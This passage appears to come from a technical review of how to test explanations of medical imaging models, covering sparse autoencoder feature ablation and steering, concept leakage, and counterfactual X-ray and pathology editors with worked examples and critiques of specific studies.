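For occlusion, median faithfulness was 0.818 with colour and −0.630 without, and the colour network scored higher for every method. This is weak evidence that colour makes explanations more faithful, because the colour network had flagged 85 of the 125 at-risk heartbeats and the plain network only 23, and a predicted risk that is already low cannot fall much. Across methods, the correlation between faithfulness and the colour network's predicted risk was 0.91 to 0.96. When Hutchinson and colleagues compared only the 20 heartbeats that both networks had classified correctly, the colour network's advantage disappeared, and for three methods it reversed. Comparisons of faithfulness between two models therefore need to match the cases by their starting scores,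 or the explanations of the model with the higher scores will tend to look more faithful.

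## Removing concepts and features inside the model

A deletion test may show that a diagnosis depended on the base of the left lung, but not whether the model responded to fluid there, a drain or the edge of the heart. Some explanations are more specific and name a part of the network that represents a finding such as pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). A tester can remove that part without changing the image. This avoids filling in missing pixels, but the tester still has to choose a number to replace the part's output.

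### Where the named parts come from

Each layer of a network turns an image into an activation, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers from which later layers compute the score. A concept vector, such as the one for a spiculated margin, is a direction in the space of these lists. Researchers can get it by training a linear classifier to separate cases with the finding from cases without it, then scaling the classifier's weight vector to length one. The vector captures anything that distinguishes the two sets of cases. If most of the chest X-rays with an effusion also show a chest drain, the vector partly represents drains.

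In a concept bottleneck, the first stage of the network predicts a list of named findings, and the second computes the diagnosis from that list alone. Developers usually train the first stage on films in which doctors have marked the findings, so every unit has a name from the start.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of findings. It is a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a longer list of features $z$, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as

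$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the direction that belongs to feature $j$ and $b$ is a constant. Because only a few features can be active at once, many of them come to represent one recurring pattern. They have no names, so a person or a language model has to look at the cases that activate a feature most strongly and work out what they have in common.

### Accurate labels for unused features

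Researchers usually test a feature's label by checking how well it fits the cases that activate the feature. *MedSAE* (2025) used a language model to name features of MedCLIP, a model that links chest X-rays with text. The best-scoring name, which begins with "severe pulmonary edema", had a detection accuracy of 0.82. In *Histoscope* (2026), two pathologists judged that 82% of the image panels for features of a pathology model showed a single pattern. Of 38 features that the software had labelled as mixed, 32 also showed a single pattern, usually one that occurs in several diagnoses.

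These results describe the features but don't show that any diagnosis depends on them, because a network can represent a finding that its later layers don't use. For example, a general-purpose model of tissue images may have correctly labelled features for the scanner and for inflammation, and a tumour classifier built on it may still give both a weight of zero.

The largest of the descriptive studies has the same limit, because it did not change any feature inside a diagnostic model. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on 909,873 CT and MRI slices of normal anatomy, using activations from two foundation models (large models that developers reuse for many tasks). A language model picked the right description out of five for 70 of 100 features in one model and 83 of 100 in the other, where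 guessing would get 20. New classifiers that used only ten features recovered 87.8% of the first model's AUC of 0.907 on anatomical tasks, but guessing would recover 55%. These results show what information the features contain but not what a diagnosis depends on.

### Subtracting a direction

To find out whether a model uses a feature, the tester has to change it and rerun the model:

1. Choose the layer and the feature, using different cases from those in the test.
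2. Run the model on a case and record its scores for every diagnosis.
3. Set the feature to zero, to its average over a group of patients, or to its value in another patient.
4. Run the remaining layers on the edited activation.
5. Record the change in the target diagnosis and in all the others.
6. Repeat the test with control edits of the same size.

For a concept vector $v$ of length one, the amount of the concept in an activation $h$ is the dot product $h\cdot v$. Setting it to zero gives

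$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v.$$

In an invented network, each activation has only two numbers. For one patient $h=(3,1)$, and the effusion vector is $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$, which has length 1. The component of $h$ along $v$ is $h\cdot v = 1.8+0.8 = 2.6$. Removing this component gives $h' = (3,1)-2.6\,(0.6,\,0.8) = (1.44,\,-1.08)$. The component of $h'$ along $v$ is $0.6\times1.44-0.8\times1.08=0$.

Suppose the network computes the log-odds of effusion as $h_1+h_2-3$ and the log-odds of an enlarged heart as $h_1-h_2-1$. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, so zero means a probability of 50%. The effusion concept has an average value of 1.0 across patients and a value of 0.4 in one patient.

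| Edit | New activation | Effusion: log-odds (probability) | Enlarged heart: log-odds (probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3.00, 1.00) | 1.00 (0.73) | 1.00 (0.73) |
| Concept set to zero | (1.44, −1.08) | −2.64 (0.07) | 1.52 (0.82) |
| Concept set to the average | (2.04, −0.28) | −1.24 (0.22) | 1.32 (0.79) |
| Concept set to the other patient's value | (1.68, −0.76) | −2.08 (0.11) | 1.44 (0.81) |
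| Control: subtract 2.6 along (0.8, −0.6) | (0.92, 2.56) | 0.48 (0.62) | −2.64 (0.07) |

Removing the concept lowers the effusion score far more than the control does, as expected if the model uses the concept. The score for an enlarged heart also moves a little, because the directions for the two diagnoses partly overlap. If the heart score had moved as far as the effusion score, the removed direction would matter for diagnosis in general, and the label "pleural effusion" would be misleading.

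With an autoencoder, the tester usually removes a feature by subtracting its contribution, $z_j d_j$. Projecting out $d_j$ would also remove whatever the other features contribute along that direction, because an autoencoder's features are rarely at right angles to each other.

### Zero, average or another patient

Setting a feature to zero assumes that zero means the finding is absent. This is reasonable for an autoencoder feature, which is zero in most cases, and for a bottleneck unit that gives the probability of a finding. But zero has no special meaning for a concept vector. If films with an effusion have values around 5 along the vector and films without one have values around 3, zero is unlike either, and the later layers may respond to the unusual activation, much as a convolutional network responds to black squares.

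Replacing a feature with its average across patients keeps the edit closer to normal values, but it assumes that the average patient is neutral. If half the patients in a ward have an effusion, the average still contains about half the effusion signal. If a feature is either off or strongly active, its average may be a value that no patient has.

Replacing the value with one from another patient, called resampling, at least uses a value that the network has produced. The tester has to assume that the borrowed value fits with the rest of the activation, which may not be true if the donor is a child and the patient is an adult. The result also depends on the donor, so the tester should use many of them. Using donors without an effusion tests how much the diagnosis depends on the effusion being present, while using random donors tests how much the score depends on that patient's particular value.

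### Controls for an internal edit

Any large enough change to an activation will disturb the output, so the standard control is to make a change of equal size in a random direction. The activations of MAIRA-2, a model that writes chest X-ray reports, contain 4,096 numbers, and the component along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of the activation's length. Projecting out that component would change almost nothing, and nearly any concept would look important by comparison. The tester should therefore subtract a vector as long as the one removed for the concept, and repeat this for many random directions.

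Random directions are a weak control because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and later layers have learned to respond to the directions that vary most. A stricter control uses other features of the same autoencoder that are active about as often and as strongly as the target feature.

The autoencoder adds an error of its own because $\hat{h}$ is never exactly $h$. If the tester replaces the activation with a version rebuilt from the edited features, the score changes even when the edit is empty. Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, avoid this by rebuilding the activation twice, with the edited features $z'$ and with the original ones, and adding only the difference:

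$$h' = h + \alpha\,[\,\text{decode}(z') - \text{decode}(z)\,],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The error cancels. When they used the rebuilt activation instead, the reports got sharply worse from a strength of 0.25 upwards. The correction has a cost, though. Whatever the autoencoder failed to capture stays in the activation, and that remainder may include evidence of the finding.

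Good reconstruction doesn't prove that features are meaningful either. Wesp and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a network with random weights. Some reproduced more than 90% of the variance in its activations, but the AUC on anatomical tasks never exceeded 0.651.

### A feature for formal questions

In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) used several of these controls on MedGemma 4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images. The model sometimes gives opposite answers to two wordings of the same question. They collected 158 such pairs about chest X-rays and found an autoencoder feature, number 3818, whose value often differed strongly between the two wordings. Its value was 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?", and high values went with more cautious answers.

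They then ran the reworded question with the feature's contribution set to its value for the original question. This is a form of resampling with an unusually good donor, because both questions are about the same patient and film. On average, the edit undid 44.8% of the change in the model's preference for "yes" over "no", and it fully reversed the answer in 23 of the 158 cases. Next they set the feature to zero for every question in a larger set. The share of answers that changed with rewording fell from 15.6% to 10.8%, while accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.9%.

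As a control, they zeroed a feature with almost the same average activity (289 against 302), and the share of changed answers stayed almost the same, at 15.4%. But they had picked this feature partly because it did not predict changed answers, so zeroing it was likely to have little effect. The five other features that best predicted changed answers are a stronger comparison, and zeroing all five together reduced the share only to 14.1%.

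In another control, the same edit was applied to 158 cases where the answer had not changed, and it moved the model's preference by just 0.03 log-odds, against 1.31 in the main test. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the edit subtracts the difference in the feature between the two wordings, and that difference, and therefore the edit, was probably smaller in these cases. Results on X-rays from a Spanish hospital are more convincing. Zeroing the feature also reduced changed answers there, from 42.4% to 33.8%, although the researchers had found the feature using American films.

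There is therefore fairly good evidence that the model uses feature 3818, but the feature represents the question's wording. Recovery was similar for every finding, from 40% for collapsed lung tissue to 48% for an enlarged heart, so the feature doesn't explain any particular diagnosis.

### Hundreds of features, one at a time

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also removed features, working with three models that write chest X-ray reports. At each of four layers, they selected about 500 features whose activity differed between good and bad reports. They zeroed each feature in turn, had the model rewrite reports for 100 patients, and counted four kinds of error with GREEN, a language model that compares a report with the radiologist's.

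In one layer of RadVLM, the main model, zeroing individual features reduced errors of severity for 450 of them and increased these errors for 14. In a later layer, 494 of the 500 features seemed to protect against false findings. Any disturbance at that layer may shift the reports in the same direction, which is a simpler explanation than almost every feature having the same specific function. Chance could also contribute, because the test compares every feature with the same 100 original reports. If those reports contained unusually many errors of severity, almost any edit would appear to reduce them. Comparison with random edits of equal size would separate a feature's own effect from this general shift.

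The researchers then combined the edits, zeroing the features that seemed harmful and doubling those that seemed helpful. On 3,314 test films, RadVLM missed 654 fewer findings but reported 1,112 more false ones. Total significant errors rose from 15,379 to 16,014, which a test that counted only missed findings would not have shown. The GREEN score still improved, from 27.7% to 28.8%, because its formula rewards a recovered finding more than it penalizes a false one.

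### Turning a feature up

The reverse test, called steering, increases a feature and checks whether the finding appears in the output. It resembles the sufficiency test for image regions and has the same limit. Even if increasing a feature can produce a diagnosis of effusion, the model may have relied on something else to diagnose a particular patient.

In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) steered Microsoft's MAIRA-2. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the model's middle layer and used GPT-4o to name the features. They gave GPT-4o only text because they doubted its ability to read X-rays. They scored each name by how well it predicted whether the feature would be active in new examples. Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 46% scored below the chance level of 0.5.

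They then took a set of well-labelled features and either added ten times a feature's direction to the activation at every word and image position or subtracted it. Neither edit is the same as zeroing the feature, and where a feature is already off, subtracting pushes the activation to a value the feature never produces. They tested the edits on 7,906 studies, and a language model judged whether each report had changed on the intended topic, other topics, or both.

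The feature for pleural effusion worked fairly well. One report that had ruled out an effusion now described a small one on the left, but the suspected infection at the base of that lung also became probable atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). For this feature, 27.4% of reports changed both on the topic and elsewhere. Even the best feature in the set produced changes limited to its topic in only 11.3% of reports. In about 35% of cases, nothing changed.

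One of the failures shows that a feature with a high label score may not have the intended effect on reports. The feature labeled "immediate notification of findings by telephone" had a label score of 0.86, slightly better than the 0.84 for the effusion feature. When the researchers increased it, one report gained a pneumothorax and a second effusion but did not mention a telephone call. More than half of the reports changed on other topics, and almost none changed on the intended one.

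MAIRA-2 may still use the features despite these failures. An edit of one fixed size at every position may be too strong for some features and too weak for others, and adding an effusion to a report that already describes one should change nothing. Bouzid and colleagues also say the autoencoder may not have separated the concepts properly. *SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in pathology. It turned edited features back into tissue images, and steering a single feature often caused unintended changes or visible artefacts.

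### Removing tissue folds

The clearest result from zeroing features comes from pathology. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, trained an autoencoder on more than 120 million tissue patches from 32 types of cancer. The autoencoder has 40,960 features, 30 of which are active in any one patch. They applied it to a classifier that detects breast cancer in lymph nodes, ranked the features by estimated importance, and zeroed them in that order on 1,000 patches that the classifier had called tumour. Removing the top five features changed the classification to "normal" in over 80% of the patches.

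Kim and colleagues compared this with zeroing features in random order. That comparison is informative only if the random order draws from the features active in the patch, because nearly all of the 40,960 features are already zero. Removing the five most active features would be another useful control, since losing any five large ones might be enough to break the prediction.

They also tested a classifier with a known shortcut, training it on patches where tissue folds were associated with normal samples and testing it on patches where folds were associated with tumours. Its sensitivity, the share of tumours it caught, was 0.990 on data with the original pattern and 0.612 on the reversed data. Zeroing five features for tissue folds, without retraining, raised sensitivity on the reversed data to 0.950. This is strong evidence that the features carried the shortcut. But sensitivity alone doesn't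 measure how selective the edit was, because it would also rise if the edit pushed every patch towards "tumour". A tester should also check false alarms.

### Leaks and substitutes

A concept bottleneck model is harder to test than it looks. Its diagnosis can depend only on the named findings, but the number it computes for a finding such as "opacity" can also encode other information. For example, if films with an opacity get a value of 0.9 when they come from one hospital and 0.8 when they come from another, the stage that makes the diagnosis can learn to recognise the hospital from the difference. Researchers call this leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) gives the example of a model whose only concepts come from a local biopsy, and which learns to encode the presence of metastases in them because that helps to predict the outcome.

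Leakage makes the removal test overstate how much the model relies on the named concept. If the "opacity" unit also encodes the hospital, setting it to zero removes both, and the tester attributes the whole fall in the score to the opacity. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy above the best that the true concepts allow. If a perfect predictor with the true findings would be right 80% of the time and the model is right 86% of the time, the leakage is 6 points. A result of zero doesn't rule leakage out, because a model can use its concepts badly and make up the loss with leaked information. A more direct check is to replace the unit's value with that of another patient for whom doctors marked the same finding. If the score changes by more than a little, the unit carries information other than the finding.

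The opposite error can occur when the model has another source of the same information, so that removing a feature it uses has no effect. MAIRA-2's autoencoder has at least two features for atelectasis, and Bouzid and colleagues found seven apparent repetitions among the 61 best-labelled features. Zeroing only one of the atelectasis features may change nothing even if the diagnosis depends on atelectasis, just as removing the hospital's token changed nothing while its lettering remained. Later layers can also recover the finding from other positions in the image or text. Testers therefore need to remove related features as a group and at every position, as Kim and colleagues did with the five features for tissue folds.

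Retraining makes it much easier for a model to substitute other features for the removed ones. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) used an autoencoder with 3,840 features on images of prostate cancer tissue. They ranked the features by how well they revealed which of two scanners had produced an image, zeroed the highest-ranked ones, and then trained a classifier to predict relapse within five years. On images from the two scanners, its AUC was 0.693 with all the features and 0.692 with only 340 left. On images prepared in other ways, the AUC rose slightly, from 0.609 to 0.622.

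This experiment intervened on features but, as with ROAR, removed them before the classifier was trained, so it didn't test a finished model. The result shows that 340 features are enough to learn the task about as well, but a classifier trained on all 3,840 may still use the other 3,500, and zeroing them could change many of its predictions.

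## Counterfactual images that change one finding

A counterfactual image changes the film, whereas setting an effusion feature to zero changes numbers inside the model. An editing program removes the fluid and is meant to leave the patient's ribs, heart and hospital tag as they were. The tester needs no access to the model's internals, and the altered film has no black square in it. The weak point is the editor, which is usually a neural network and may have learned shortcuts of its own.

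### An explanation, or a test of one

Sometimes the edited image is itself the explanation. A doctor sees a film that scored 0.80 for pleural effusion beside an edited copy that scores 0.20, and concludes that removing the fluid at the base of the left lung lowered the score. The scores are certain because they come from running the model on both images, but the doctor may be wrong about what changed the result. If the edit also removed a chest drain, the model may have responded to that instead.

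In other studies, the edited image tests an explanation of another kind, such as a heatmap or a written rationale. Suppose a heatmap for a high pneumonia score marks an opacity in the right lung. The test has five steps:

1. Write down what the explanation predicts. Here, removing the opacity should lower the pneumonia score, and removing the hospital's token should not.
2. Change only the finding in question.
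3. Check that the finding has changed and the rest of the film has not, without looking at the model's score.
4. Make a second copy with the same editor, asking it to change nothing of medical interest.
5. Run the model on both copies and compare the two scores with each other.

A second copy, put through the editor with no requested change, is necessary because an editor can alter the texture of the whole film. If the model's score is 0.90 for the original, 0.60 for the copy without the opacity and 0.65 for the copy with no requested change, removing the opacity accounts for only 0.05 of the 0.30 drop.

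An experiment on everyday photographs shows how large this correction can be. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used an editor to remove objects from 500 photographs, and also told the same editor to preserve them. When the tested model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the copies with the objects preserved shifted its answer probabilities by 0.079 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing an object shifted them by about 0.138. The objects clearly affected the answers, but comparing the edited photographs only with the originals would have overstated their effect more than twofold.

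### What a usable edit needs

A counterfactual image has to change the finding, keep the rest of the patient the same and look real, and the edit should be small. Researchers have no image of the same patient at the same moment without the disease, so they check these properties indirectly.

*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) proposed three measures that are now common. Let $g(x,a')$ be the image that the editor returns when asked to set an attribute of image $x$ to $a'$, let $a$ be the attribute's true value, and let $d$ be a distance between images. Then

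$$\text{composition}=d\big(x,\,g(x,a)\big),\qquad \text{reversibility}=d\big(x,\,g(g(x,a'),a)\big).$$

Composition measures how much an image changes when the editor is asked to change nothing, and reversibility measures how much it differs from the original after an edit is made and then undone. Lower is better for both. The third measure, effectiveness, is the share of edits in which a separately trained classifier detects the requested value. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that an editor that always returns the original image gets a perfect score on composition and reversibility, so those scores mean little without effectiveness.

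In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, Afaq and Raza (2026) counted an edit as valid only if the same image showed the requested change, showed no change in any other finding, and passed a quality check. On 2,400 requests to add or remove a finding, three earlier editors (RadEdit, InstructX2X and PRISM) made the requested change in 92% to 93% of cases. They also changed another finding in 7% to 9%, and only 78% to 83% of their edits were valid. With Afaq and Raza's own editor, 93.5% were valid. Two blinded readers judged 240 of the requests and found nearly the same rates of valid edits, 93.3% for the new editor and 82.1% for RadEdit.

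Part of the new editor's advantage comes from a simple final step that copies the original pixels back everywhere outside a mask. This leaves a hospital tag or a pacemaker unchanged as long as the mask doesn't cover it. But unchanged pixels don't show that the mask is in the right place. A small mask also can't handle a change that affects the whole film, such as a different camera position.

Researchers often use the amount of pixel change to measure whether an edited image still shows the same patient. Posada, Karbole and colleagues (2026) argue in *When the Edit Changes the Patient* that this confuses identity with the size of the edit. The same patient could develop a large change, while a tiny edit can redraw a blood vessel. They tested three kinds of editor on cross-sectional retinal scans from people with macular degeneration. Four clinically trained readers each judged whether the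 two scans in a pair came from the same eye, for 240 pairs that included 60 real pairs as a control. For two of the editors, the readers did about as well as on real pairs. The third, SDEdit, adds noise to a scan and then removes it while following a new description. When its settings were chosen only for realism and success, readers judged an edit and its original to be from different eyes more often than from the same eye. Lower settings preserved the eye better, with little loss of realism or success.

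Ratings of realism need real images for comparison. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), a radiologist with over 35 years of experience rated 70 edited mammograms and 30 real ones without knowing which were which. The radiologist often gave both edited and real images a 2 or 3 out of 5. Without the real images, these scores would have looked like a fault in the editing method.

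Automatic measures of realism compare two collections of images through the activations of a neural network, and their scores need a baseline. On X-ray images, *Falcon* (2026) reports a distance of 6.72 between edited and real images, compared with 4.08 between two sets of real images and 32.74 for images with the object blacked out. Because the distance describes whole collections, a low distance doesn't show that any single edit is realistic.

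To check that a change is local, Geiger and colleagues compared the average change per pixel inside the outlined disease with the average outside it. This is more informative than the total distance between the original and edited images, because removing a large effusion properly requires a large edit.

### How editors make mistakes

Many older editors are generative adversarial networks (GANs). One network turns healthy images into diseased ones, while a second learns to tell its output from real diseased images. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (Murtaza, 2026) builds on a version that is also trained so that an image translated to the other class and back matches the original. This version needs no pairs of films from the same patient. But the first network is trained to produce whatever makes its output pass for real diseased images, so if most of those come from one hospital, it can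 learn to add that hospital's token along with the disease.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To edit a film, the user adds some noise to it and has the model remove the noise while following a text prompt such as "edema" (fluid in the lungs). A setting called strength determines how much noise goes in. With too little, the finding may not appear, and with too much, the film becomes that of another patient. A second setting, guidance, exaggerates the effect of the prompt. At each step, the editor computes the noise to remove with the prompt, $\epsilon_p$, and without it, $\epsilon_0$, and uses

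$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_0+w(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_0).$$

A guidance weight of $w=4$ multiplies the difference that the prompt makes by four. If X-rays of edema in the training data usually show a large heart, that difference includes a larger heart, which guidance also amplifies. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) found this kind of effect on chest X-rays, where guidance towards a finding also shifted the patient's apparent race and sex.

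Flow matching learns a velocity at every point between an image and pure noise, which lets the editor turn an image into noise and back. The editor first compresses the film into a shorter code, then converts the code to noise while holding the patient's true attributes fixed, including "effusion present". The noise should then contain everything else about the patient. The editor reverses the process with the attribute changed to "effusion absent" and decodes the result into a new film. Compression can lose fine detail, and using too few steps adds numerical error. The noise may also retain traces of the attribute that the user wants to change.

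All three kinds of editor learn from ordinary hospital X-rays, in which certain diseases, ages and machines tend to occur together. *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes a text-guided editor that altered pleural effusion when asked to change only the patient's age. An editor with that fault could make an unbiased effusion model look biased by age.

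### RoentMod and the enlarged hearts

Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built *RoentMod*, a diffusion editor for chest X-rays, from existing parts without further training. They chose a strength of 0.4 and a guidance of 4 after a radiologist compared 100 combinations of settings on five films. They edited each of 100 films with no reported abnormality eight times, asking for a different finding each time, which gave 800 edited films. A resident and a board-certified radiologist each read 400 of these without knowing the prompts.

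The edited films looked realistic in 745 of the 800 cases (93%). The readers saw what the prompt had asked for in 89% of films for pneumonia, 92% for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), 93% for pleural effusion, 97% for edema, and 99% each for hernia and lung mass. The rates were only 76% for emphysema and 70% for nodules, so Cooke and colleagues dropped both findings.

The 93% is probably too high. Readers could write notes about realism but didn't rate it on a scale, and the researchers counted a film as artificial if the notes suggested it was. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that including no real films may have made the results optimistic.

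Whether the edits preserved the patient's identity depends on the measure. The median distance between an original and its cardiomegaly edit was 157 in one network's activations, compared with 138 between two real films of the same patient taken up to two years apart and 211 between an original and an edit of someone else's film. Another network's activations placed the edits much closer to the originals than real follow-up films were, as one would expect of copies that keep the original posture and exposure.

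Cooke and colleagues then gave normal films and their edited versions to four publicly available models: two conventional classifiers and two foundation models, Ark+ and ElixrB. They converted each score to a percentile within the whole collection and took the median change. Adding one disease raised the predictions for others in every model. In Ark+, adding a lung mass raised predictions for all the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. In ElixrB, predictions of pneumonia and edema rose by 58 to 75 points. Predictions from a classifier trained only on NIH films changed less. The researchers conclude that the models use the presence of one disease as a shortcut to predicting others.

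Percentiles can exaggerate small changes in a model's score. If most films score between 0.01 and 0.03 for hernia, a rise from 0.01 to 0.03 may move a film across most of the percentile scale without affecting any decision.

More seriously, the edited films often showed findings that the prompt had not asked for. The readers saw cardiomegaly in 92% of the edema edits and in 35% to 50% of the edits for every other finding. They saw edema in 46% of the cardiomegaly edits. A model that reports an enlarged heart after an edit for a lung mass may be right, because the edit may also have enlarged the heart.

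Heart enlargement that the edit didn't request can't explain all of these rises, though. If the heart is visibly enlarged in 40% of the mass edits and a model responds only to that, its score stays the same on the other 60%, so the median change is zero. A large median rise must come from something else, either a shortcut, a slight enlargement that the readers did not report, or a trace that the editor leaves on every film. The rises for hernia are also hard to attribute to real hernias, since the readers rarely saw unrequested findings of that kind. The rise in cardiomegaly after an edema edit, however, is largely what a good model should return.

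To separate these causes, a tester needs a copy from the same editor with no finding requested, and a reading of every edited film for all the findings. In an invented example, a tester adds a mass to 100 normal films, and the heart comes out enlarged in 40 of them. Two models return these average scores for cardiomegaly:

| Films | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Copies with no finding requested | 0.14 | 0.14 |
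| Mass added, heart still normal (60 films) | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Mass added, heart enlarged (40 films) | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| All 100 films with a mass | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Both models' averages rise from 0.10 to 0.34, so comparing edited films with originals can't distinguish the models. In the films where the heart stayed normal, adding the mass raised model A's score by only 0.02 above the copies with no finding requested, but raised model B's by 0.16, which is evidence of a shortcut in model B. The split is imperfect because a reader may miss a slight enlargement and the 60 films may differ from the 40 in other ways. Pasting the original heart back into all 100 edited films would be a stronger control.

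Cooke and colleagues compared the models' typical scores with how often the readers saw each finding, but they didn't report separate results for films without the unrequested finding, and they had no copies without a requested finding. They also trained a new classifier on both real and edited films. Its off-target responses were smaller, but they measured these using the same editor that had produced the training films, so the classifier may partly have learned to ignore the traces that editor leaves. Results on real films are better evidence that the training helped. On held-out NIH films, for instance, the AUC for edema was 0.96, compared with 0.77 for an existing classifier trained only on real NIH films.

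### RadCF and the judge's verdict

A year later, *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) introduced RadCF, a flow-matching editor. It takes four attributes instead of a text prompt: the patient's age, the patient's sex, whether there is an effusion, and the view. A posteroanterior (PA) film usually shows a standing patient, while an anteroposterior (AP) film is more common for patients too ill to stand. The researchers trained the editor on 223,414 films from Stanford and adapted it to 100,000 NIH films.

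Adapting the compression step to the new hospital system halved the error from compressing and expanding a film, from 0.097 to 0.047 in perceptual distance. Adjusting only the flow did not give the same improvement. An editor that works well at one hospital may therefore need a new check before anyone uses it to test a model at another.

RadCF changed the view in 99.6% of cases, according to the researchers' own classifier, but changed effusion in only 65.9%. A competing editor changed effusion in 99.1% of cases after extra training against a panel of classifiers, but its images were the least realistic in the comparison.

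Xing and colleagues then gave the same effusion edits to six independent judges, each a publicly available model or a classifier built on one. RadCF changed the effusion status in 32.0% to 47.2% of cases, depending on the judge. The ranking of the editors hardly varied between judges, so the judges are useful for choosing an editor, but a tester can't rely on any one success rate. When an edited film leaves a diagnostic model's effusion score unchanged, the model may not respond to effusion, or the edit may not have removed the effusion.

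The view is easier to change, and the researchers used it to look for shortcuts. They trained effusion classifiers on ten versions of the NIH data, each with a stronger association between view and effusion than the last, then switched the view of each test film. The share of effusion predictions that changed rose from 11% at the weakest association to 47% at the strongest. The AUC on unedited films stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so it would have shown the problem less clearly.

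The steady rise is good evidence, because the same editor was used at every level and its errors alone are unlikely to produce it. The starting figure of 11% is harder to interpret. Even in the least biased data, effusion was more common in PA films (17.9%) than in AP films (9.9%), so some reliance on the view was possible. Changing the view may also have changed the effusion, since the researchers' classifier gave the original effusion status for only 72.6% of the switched films. As a control, the researchers flipped, shifted and recoloured the original films, and the predictions did not change more often as the bias grew. This rules out a general sensitivity to altered images, but these films were not edited with RadCF. Passing films through RadCF without changing the view would have measured the editor's own effect.

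The researchers were more careful than Cooke and colleagues when they tried to remove the shortcut. They added edited films to the training data and then tested the new classifier with a different version of the editor. At the strongest bias, the share of changed predictions fell from 59.3% to 11.5%.

RadCF also depends on its list of four attributes, which doesn't include severity of illness. Patients with an AP film are often sicker, so the editor may alter signs of illness when it changes the view. Xing and colleagues say that they can't rule out such hidden causes, and that their images are counterfactuals relative to the fitted model and not guaranteed to be true clinical ones.

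### Counterfactuals without a generator

In September 2026, the same month as RadCF, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues proposed making counterfactuals without an image generator (*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*). They object that using a generator means explaining one black box with another. If a GAN turns a healthy scan into a diseased one, the changes may come from what the GAN has learned about disease and have little to do with the classifier.

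Their method starts with scans that the classifier has called diseased. For each, a search program hides parts of the image in many combinations and finds a small set of pixels that is enough to produce the diagnosis. A stricter version also requires that removing the set reverses the diagnosis. To explain why another scan was called healthy, the method then works as follows:

1. Find the diseased scan whose pixels are closest to those of the healthy one.
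2. Take the pixel values from that scan's explanation, and note the location of its centre.
3. Place a small rectangle at the same location on the healthy scan.
4. Move the pixel values inside the rectangle step by step towards the values from the diseased scan, running the classifier after each step.
5. If the diagnosis doesn't change within a set distance from the original, try a larger rectangle.
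6. When the diagnosis changes, smooth the outline.

The method gives the same result every time, and a doctor can choose where to change the image instead of letting the method choose. In one example, the classifier had missed a tumour on a brain MRI, and the method found a small change that was enough to make the classifier report one.

Kelly and colleagues tested 560 brain MRI slices and 277 photographs of skin lesions that classifiers had labelled negative. With the stricter explanations, they changed the diagnosis for 85% of the brain slices within a perceptual distance of 0.25, and for 67% of the skin lesions within 0.48. A GAN and a diffusion model also changed the diagnosis often, but with much larger alterations. The GAN's edited images resembled each other far more than the originals did, which suggests that it had learned one pattern and applied it to every image.

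This comparison favors images that stay close to the original, and only the new method controls that closeness directly. The method's search for sufficient pixels covers the rest of the image with a fixed value, usually black, so it has the same weakness as a deletion test. The result also depends on the shape of the patch and on which diseased scans are available.

### A realistic edit or a small one

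Kelly and colleagues write that clinical plausibility "is not a prerequisite for model auditing". If a faint rectangle makes a classifier report a tumour, an auditor should know, and a generator restricted to realistic tumours would never find that rectangle. Murtaza argues, by contrast, that methods that look for the smallest change produce images that don't make sense, and that a doctor learns more from a believable image of what the scan should have looked like.

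Realistic and unrealistic edits can both mislead. A realistic edit may show a tumour with swelling around it because the generator has learned that the two occur together, even if the classifier responds only to a bright spot. No patient has a faint rectangle in the brain, so a classifier that responds to one may still rely on proper signs of disease in every real scan.

The choice between a minimal edit and a realistic one depends on the claim under test. A minimal edit is enough to show that a very small change can make the classifier report a tumour, which is a claim about the classifier's boundary. The claim that the classifier called a film positive because of the effusion is about real patients, so testing it requires an edit that a patient could show, a check that the effusion has gone, and a control copy from the same editor. Some researchers doubt that even this is enough. *Healthy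 Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* omits a comparison of predictions on matched pairs, on the grounds that it would reveal little about what the classifier had learned.

Repeating the edit with different methods can help a tester judge whether a fall in the score comes from the editing itself. A GAN, a flow model and a patch of copied pixels make different mistakes, so a fall that appears with all three is unlikely to come from any one method's mistakes. Running the edited image through other classifiers also helps. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) does this with photographs of faces, making an image that changes one classifier's output and recording which other classifiers' outputs also change. In radiology, an edit made to lower an effusion score might also lower the score of a separate classifier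 for chest drains. The tester would then know to check whether the edit had removed a drain before attributing the lower effusion score to the change in fluid.

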